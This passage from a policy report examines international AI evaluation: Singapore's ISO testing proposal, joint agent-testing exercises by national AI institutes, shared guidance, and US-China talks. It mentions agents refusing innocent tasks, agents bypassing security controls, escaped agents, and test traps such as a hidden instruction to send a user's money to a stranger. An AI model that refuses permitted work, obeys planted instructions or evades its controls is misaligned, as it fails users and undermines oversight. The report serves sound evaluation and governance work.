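Singapore is closer to the United States than to China, though. In the same speech, Fu announced a partnership with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) to "jointly shape international standards" in AI and three other technologies. Fu announced no equivalent partnership with China. ANSI is a private body, but it represents the United States at ISO and runs the secretariat of SC 42. The partnership gives Singapore an experienced ally on the committee, but it may also make Chinese delegates more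 suspicious of Singapore's drafts.

### Work with ASEAN members

Singapore has tried to bring its neighbours into this work through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). IMDA and Enterprise Singapore report that the country leads AI work in an ASEAN group on digital trade standards and has a leading role in another on AI governance. During the April plenary, the first in an ASEAN country, Singapore and ANSI ran a training workshop on AI standards for ASEAN members. ISO also held a workshop there for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries.

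The training could eventually lead neighbouring countries to vote on the standard as well as use it. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee, listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, and Singapore was the only one from ASEAN. SC 42 has a different membership, but any neighbour that joined it as a participating member would have a full vote. It wouldn't necessarily vote with Singapore. Indonesia, for instance, might want the specification to require tests in every language a chatbot offers, which would raise costs for companies that have only English test sets.

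The larger benefit would be mutual recognition, which Fu said Singapore wants to expand. A Vietnamese company could then have its chatbot tested once, by an accredited laboratory in Singapore or Vietnam, and use the report in Thailand. Governments would first need a common test method, and 42119-8 is a plausible candidate. But its qualitative approach could cause trouble, because a Thai regulator that accepted a Vietnamese report based on 50 prompts would soon want a minimum number of prompts, and ASEAN would have to negotiate the figure that the ISO text left out. No ASEAN government appears to have committed to using the specification.

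### How much of the text is Singapore's?

The scope that ISO listed in June 2026 matches the one in BSI's copy of the proposal, apart from a missing hyphen. By then, no delegation had persuaded the committee to add images, agents or attacks on training data, or to drop safety. The detailed requirements matter more, and they could have changed even though the scope didn't. National bodies' comments on a working draft aren't normally public, so outsiders can't tell whether American, Chinese or German experts have rewritten the requirements.

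Singapore had also conceded a good deal before the vote. In the proposal, it promises to build on Korea's red-teaming document and to refer to ISO/IEC 23282, a project on evaluating language systems, instead of writing competing rules. The drafters must coordinate with that project's working group. The proposal also cites joint tests by several countries' AI safety institutes and a Japanese guide to red teaming, and lists Moonshot and Britain's Inspect as examples of existing tools. This makes the text easier for others to support, but much of its content will come from elsewhere. If Korea's definition of red teaming changes, Singapore's document may have to change with it.

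Singapore's domestic tools are more specific than the ISO proposal. AI Verify calculates particular measures of fairness, and the Starter Kit matches tests to five risks. The proposal keeps Moonshot's combination of benchmarks and red teaming and, like the Starter Kit, addresses how to interpret results. A company that already follows the kit would probably need few changes to comply with the ISO specification, which on its own would leave a company to work out most of the test for itself.

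Singapore has so far influenced the committee's agenda, but no foreign regulator or buyer is publicly known to have chosen a test because of 42119-8, which is unsurprising because the document doesn't exist yet. Choy Sauw Kook, a director-general at Enterprise Singapore, said at the plenary that "impact is measured by adoption." Singapore's domestic tools have come closer by that measure. More than 20 companies and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, advised on the agent kit, though this doesn't show that they follow it.

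### Can the specification keep up?

Ng told the plenary that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace", and Part 2 of this series, a 34-page overview of AI testing, had been slow to produce. It apparently took three years and eight months from registration to release. Genorma, a catalogue of standards, shows a project with a matching description, apparently the same one under an earlier number, registered on 21 February 2022. The final vote ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives 3 November 2025 as the release date. ETRI, which led the work, puts the effort at more than five years.

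At the same pace, Singapore's specification would appear around May 2029, though it will likely come somewhat sooner. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new proposals, marks most of them "SDT 36". This seems to mean a 36-month schedule, which would put publication in September 2028. Some projects move faster. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* was an approved work item without a final draft when Singapore wrote its proposal in 2025, and it had reached the approval stage by June 2026. But even 36 months is a long time in this field, since a developer that released a new version every 59 days, as Z.ai did in the summer of 2026, would release about 18 in that time.

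Leaving out the numbers partly addresses this problem, since general rules on method go out of date more slowly than lists of prompts. The scope is more likely to become outdated. A text-to-text test of the Australian booking agent would check its messages, which might be polite and accurate, but not what it did to the waiting list. Singapore's agency evidently saw this gap, since it published the agent kit while the ISO draft was still in preparation.

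SC 42 could widen the scope to include agents. It has previously approved a revised scope for a standard on AI system logs (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). But covering agents would require new rules on permissions, tools and containment, and probably another year or more of drafting. Finishing the text-only document and starting a separate part for agents might be quicker.

Either way, a ministry that adopts the specification will need another source for the number of prompts, the prompts themselves and the latest attacks. IMDA would like foreign ministries to get these details from its Starter Kit, which it can revise without asking SC 42. Ministries could instead get them from Inspect or NIST's guidance and still comply with the standard that Singapore proposed.

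## International cooperation on AI evaluation

Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union also work together on evaluation in a ten-member group that does not include China. The group has run joint tests and published guidance that draws on several members' national methods. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold separate talks on AI.

### Two accounts of one network

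The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

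The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the Network's change of name to its evolving priorities and announces that Britain will coordinate the group's work. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Dropping it from the Network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the group, although neither government gave that as a reason.

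In February 2026 the Network published its first list of agreed practices, and its two most powerful testers presented the list differently. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes members learning from each other and promises that Britain will turn the results into detailed guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and says that American participation aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. According to NIST, the emerging consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, such as the draft on benchmark evaluations released two weeks earlier.

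Britain also has national ambitions for the Network. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "lead from the front" and "shape the global future of AI". The American statement is more open about these ambitions, which gives a Korean or Kenyan official who reads it reason to wonder whether CAISI backs a method because it measures well or because it suits American companies.

The members agreed on eight points that few evaluators would dispute, including that evaluators should have a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for mistakes, and report how uncertain their results are. They left five harder questions open, including how much information evaluators should share and whether a test should start from a theory of how the model could cause real harm.

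### The 2025 tests of AI agents

The Network had published three joint testing exercises by November 2026, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The first took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and the second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first as a pilot, and the second tested how safely models answered questions in several languages. The third, published in July 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. It aimed to improve test methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

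Of the ten members, only the United States did not take part in the third exercise. The published reports contain no explanation for its absence. The American centre had received its new name and mandate the month before.

Singapore led the first half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In some leak tests, the request left out information the agent needed. For example, the agent might be asked to email someone who shared a name with other contacts, and a careful agent would ask which one the user meant.

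*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a test of AI agents with 156 tasks in each language and 132 simulated tools. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The institutes translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore then ran two unnamed models through its Moonshot software. Two other models and human reviewers judged the results.

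| Model | Role | Average result | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Passed 46% of tasks | 33–57% |
| B (smaller, open-weight) | Agent | Passed 23% of tasks | 14–35% |
| C (large, closed) | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23% | 15–36% |
| D (smaller, open-weight) | Judge | Disagreed with people on 28% | 23–41% |

In the second exercise, where models only answered questions, the best pass rates reached about 99 per cent. The later exercise, which tested agents, used different models and subjects, so its lower pass rates are only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

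An agent could also fail a task without doing anything dangerous. It failed if it refused an innocent request and, in some tests, if it couldn't work its tools. In the English-language tests, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore combines safety with competence, and a clumsy but harmless agent would score badly.

Singapore ran each model only once in each language. With 156 tasks, the 95 per cent interval is up to about 8 percentage points either side of a score, which means many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Model A beat Model B in every language, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference between the models.

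### Why the same test gave different answers

In Singapore's half of the exercise, one laboratory ran the main test for everyone, so most of the disagreement was about how to mark the results. When a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, the human markers recognised a crime, but the judge models classed the request as innocent. In other tasks, the agent started on a harmful request, then stopped to ask a question. The human markers failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished.

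Human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess.

Language made the marking less reliable. The judge models were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, and they disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. (Model D's developer claims support only for English.) A ministry that relied on the automatic marks could think a model was safer in one language than another when only the marking differed. Translation also caused errors. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail even if the agent did everything right.

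France and Korea ran their own variations. The judge model's instructions included working out whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew, so France wrote new instructions without that step. Korea ran Model A five times at each of eleven temperature settings and found no significant difference in safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more often, with the fraud tests the only exception. Korea could not identify the cause of the exception, though the judges may have marked some answers wrongly.

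Britain led the other half of the exercise, on cyberattacks. Three laboratories, from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, tested two open models on tasks from the public benchmarks Cybench and InterCode. They began with the same temperature, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each laboratory changed different settings. This is the closest the Network has come to the comparison between laboratories that a credible standard needs. But UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, does not list the three laboratories' starting scores side by side, so readers can't tell from it how closely their results agreed before the settings changed.

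Raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy but hardly changed the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and removing a single tool or changing a single prompt made little difference overall.

Faults in the simulated computers may have mattered more. The models ran into them on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A stronger model would probably have worked around the faults, so the weaker ones may have scored lower than they should have. Two laboratories could follow the same protocol and still get different scores if one had a faulty setup, and they would have to read the transcripts to find out why.

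The result on token limits was soon outdated. Less than a year later, UK AISI's limit for Claude Mythos Preview was 40 times higher, and even that may have been too low. The 2025 testers had warned that stronger models might behave differently. They recommended finding the point at which extra tokens stop helping and setting the limit above it. An international standard could keep this advice even as the right number changes.

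### Who ran the models

A country can take part in a joint test without learning to run one. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes in charge ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya marked answers in the second exercise and wrote new fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either. The same is true of Canada, so the explanation is not simply that Kenya is poorer. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

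This division of work is efficient and removes one source of variation. But if Singapore runs every model, the exercise can't show whether Kenya would have got the same result. The division also makes the scoring harder to correct. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automatic judges were least reliable, and Kenya's staff were best placed to notice the errors, but Kenya had not designed the scoring system.

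Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work, with the right to publish its findings and reuse the data. Small institutes might struggle to find the staff. It would still be worth trying, because a government that can run the test itself doesn't have to take the leading countries' word for the results. The leading countries might lose some influence, but the shared method would be more credible.

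### Whose methods are in the 2026 guidance?

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed guidance on automated evaluations, mainly for evaluators who test models built by other organisations. The guidance is direct evidence that national test methods can enter an international text.

The largest contribution came from the United States. The guidance takes its three principles for designing a test protocol from NIST's draft: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. It repeatedly cites the same draft for details. It also cites a NIST paper on cheating and a joint paper by the American and British institutes on reading transcripts.

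Britain contributed most to the advice on getting the best performance out of a model. The recommended way of dividing questions between tuning and final testing comes from UK AISI. The document also uses the British term "capability elicitation" rather than NIST's "performance optimisation". It lists Singapore's Moonshot alongside Britain's Inspect as suitable software, and refers to Singapore's Starter Kit on matching a test to its commercial purpose. A company that screens job applicants, for instance, has to decide whether missing a good candidate is worse than letting a weak one through. A footnote cites the EU's Code of Practice on the qualities that a test should have.

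These references may give the national documents more influence than the shared text suggests. If NIST changes its draft, evaluators who follow the Network's links will get the new American advice without the other nine members' agreement. But the guidance is voluntary, and it is too early to know how many evaluators use it.

In February the members agreed on eight points, one of which was that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Two of their three joint exercises had studied this at length, but the July guidance gives hardly any advice on how to do it.

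### Does agreement stop where strategic interests begin?

The guidance does not cover red teaming, agents, studies of how much a model helps a person (known as uplift), tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. These are among the subjects on which governments have the most to hide or lose. The United States keeps its benchmarks for cyberattacks classified, and its testing centre, acting alone, published a draft on measuring uplift in November 2026.

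The focus on automated tests also has less suspicious explanations. The Network chose these tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it built on NIST's draft, which has much the same focus. The draft explains that agents raise extra problems, such as how to contain them safely, and that other documents cover these in more depth. It also leaves out how to build a new evaluation, though that information is hardly secret.

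The members' other work also suggests they can cooperate on sensitive subjects. Nine of them had already tested agents together on fraud and cyberattacks, and Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. After the July meeting in Seoul, AISI reported that the next guidance would focus particularly on agents.

Timing is a less convincing explanation for the missing advice on interpretation. Members that agreed on what a score means would be close to agreeing on when to restrict a model, and their laws and interests differ too much for that. The American centre, for example, must resist foreign rules like the EU's if it considers them burdensome. So far, members seem to have been able to agree on dangerous subjects but not on decisions about models. The guidance on agents will be a better test of this, especially if it covers how to measure hacking ability and which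 results are worrying.

### Should the institutes write standards themselves?

The Network finished its guidance about seven months after its San Diego meeting, while Singapore's ISO project will probably take three years or more. The institutes also run tests themselves, so they are likely to notice when their guidance stops working, and they can correct it without a vote of 40 national bodies.

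The Network is a closed group, so its guidance lacks the standing of an ISO standard under WTO rules. Outsiders such as China, India and Brazil have no formal way to demand changes. ISO gives them one, but its process is slower and the resulting text is often vaguer.

The institutes could draft a method, try it in several laboratories and fix its faults, and their national standards bodies could then propose it to SC 42. Singapore has already done something similar by citing the Network's joint tests in its ISO proposal.

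A group that brings a finished text to ISO may meet the same resistance China met with WAPI. The nine countries in the Network would have at most nine votes in SC 42, so they would need to persuade others. Results from a joint test, including the failures, would probably help more than agreed wording.

### What allies and rivals can share

Governments also have to decide what to tell each other about their tests. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible through "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain the purpose and method of every test but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about chemical weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. A foreign ministry could judge how careful the testers were but could not check the most important questions.

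Close allies can go further, as Britain and the United States have by testing models together before release and using the same simulated network. Rivals would have to be more careful, especially with elicitation, because a technique that improves a model's performance in a cyber test could also improve it in a real attack. A set of hard hacking tasks would be useful training material. A rival could also use results from unreleased models to judge how far ahead the other country was.

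Rivals could cooperate on a lot of useful evaluation work at relatively low risk. They could exchange statistical methods, formats for recording results, ways to detect cheating, and rules for containing AI agents. Both sides gain from better containment, since an escaped agent can damage computers in either country. Help with measurement might also let a rival improve its models, but much of this knowledge is already public, so the added benefit would be small.

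An American and a Chinese laboratory could start by running the same open-weight model on the same published maths problems. Neither would have to reveal a secret, and if their scores differed, they could compare transcripts to find out why. If this worked, they would know how to compare results before a crisis forced them to, though their success would not prove that either would be honest about a biological weapons test.

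The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide first what their work will inform and which results would change the next step. This advice is also useful for joint tests. A joint test that could not affect anyone's decision might be good diplomacy, but it would be a poor use of scarce specialists.

### OpenAI's proposal for American leadership

OpenAI wants the United States to set national rules for AI safety and then lead an international system built on them. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum of governments and independent experts that would set standards and assess what AI systems can do (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology.

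In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented new safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as a step towards a national standard and a US-led global framework. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* similarly argues that the United States needs a strong national foundation before it can lead on international standards.

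In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on 9 September for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the proposal includes common testing methods and independent assessment. Developers would also have to evaluate a model's alignment before deploying it and give prompt written notice when a model got around its security controls.

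OpenAI has much to gain. It was preparing to go public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and investors tend to like predictable rules. One national standard could be cheaper to follow than many state laws, and a large developer can afford testing that a small competitor can't. The forum could also bring OpenAI customers, because a ministry might accept an American test just to get American models.

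The rules would also bind OpenAI, which would have had to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI's interest in the proposal is a reason to examine the details rather than dismiss the idea. The weakest part is Altman's promise of impartial analysis, because India or Brazil would have good reason to doubt a forum that was led by one government and rewarded members with that country's products.

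It is also unclear who would build the forum. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* reports that President Trump has rejected worldwide AI regulation and that the federal bills on reporting AI incidents had stalled by October. OpenAI is supporting a private effort called Appia. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says Appia's aim is to make assessment practices work across organisations and jurisdictions, which could help governments that later want to recognise each other's results.

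### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China do not jointly test AI models, but they have begun to discuss testing. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, American officials announced a plan for a line to report AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

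The US and Chinese governments published similar accounts of what Trump and Xi had agreed. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry described a channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. The White House's account called the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that term.

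Testing became an explicit part of the plan in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes this from his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Exchanging practices is a modest aim because neither country would have to hand over a model or accept the other's results.

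When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state-affiliated Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By early December neither government appeared to have published a shared test method or the results of a separate session on evaluation.

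The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The incident line also has practical problems. Someone has to define an incident and decide who answers the call. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, so the US government might have nothing to pass on. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides the work among several agencies and has no single counterpart to the American testing centre. Even a shared definition of an incident would therefore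 be useful, and it would be easier to agree on than a shared test of weapons knowledge.

### What mutual recognition would require

Governments that recognised each other's AI test results would have to agree on how to measure, but each could set its own limit. If a laboratory in Seoul measured how often a bank's chatbot leaked customer data, France could accept the figure and still reject the chatbot for exceeding a stricter French limit.

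The joint exercise of 2025 used only 156 tasks, too few for a precise pass-or-fail test. With that many tasks, a model that would complete 46 per cent of such tasks on average has about a one in six chance of reaching a pass mark of 50 per cent. A developer that failed in Seoul could then try another country's laboratory and might pass by chance. To limit this, governments would need to use larger samples and require companies to disclose every attempt.

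Several of the necessary parts exist, but mostly for other products or in an early form.

| What governments need | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A common test method | The Network's guidance and Singapore's ISO draft | Agreed questions, settings and numbers of attempts |
| Evidence that laboratories agree | Joint tests, including one with shared cyber settings | Regular comparisons with each laboratory's results |
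| Competent laboratories | ISO/IEC 17025 and Singapore's accreditation scheme | Accreditation for frontier tests that other countries accept |
| Proof of which model was tested | Digital fingerprints for downloaded models | A reliable way to identify models that run on a company's servers |
| A legal agreement | The Common Criteria arrangement for security products | An equivalent for AI, with rules on expiry and withdrawal |

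Proving which model a laboratory tested is especially important for AI, because a developer can change an online service after the test without telling anyone, and the new version may behave differently under the same name. The agreement would have to specify which changes end recognition, and these should probably include new training and weaker filters.

Ordinary business products are the best place for governments to start recognising each other's AI tests. Many companies sell similar chatbots in several countries, the tests reveal few secrets, and a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic. Governments could recognise one type of test first, such as tests for data leaks, to avoid the overreach of the early Common Criteria agreement.

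For frontier models, recognition would reduce the chance of a leak or theft, because a developer could give a version without safeguards to one trusted laboratory instead of ten. The other governments would then depend on a laboratory whose most important tests they might never see. If that laboratory were American, they would also depend on the White House, which interrupted even Britain's access in September 2026. They might reasonably ask to have their own staff present, or to repeat part of the test, before accepting the result.
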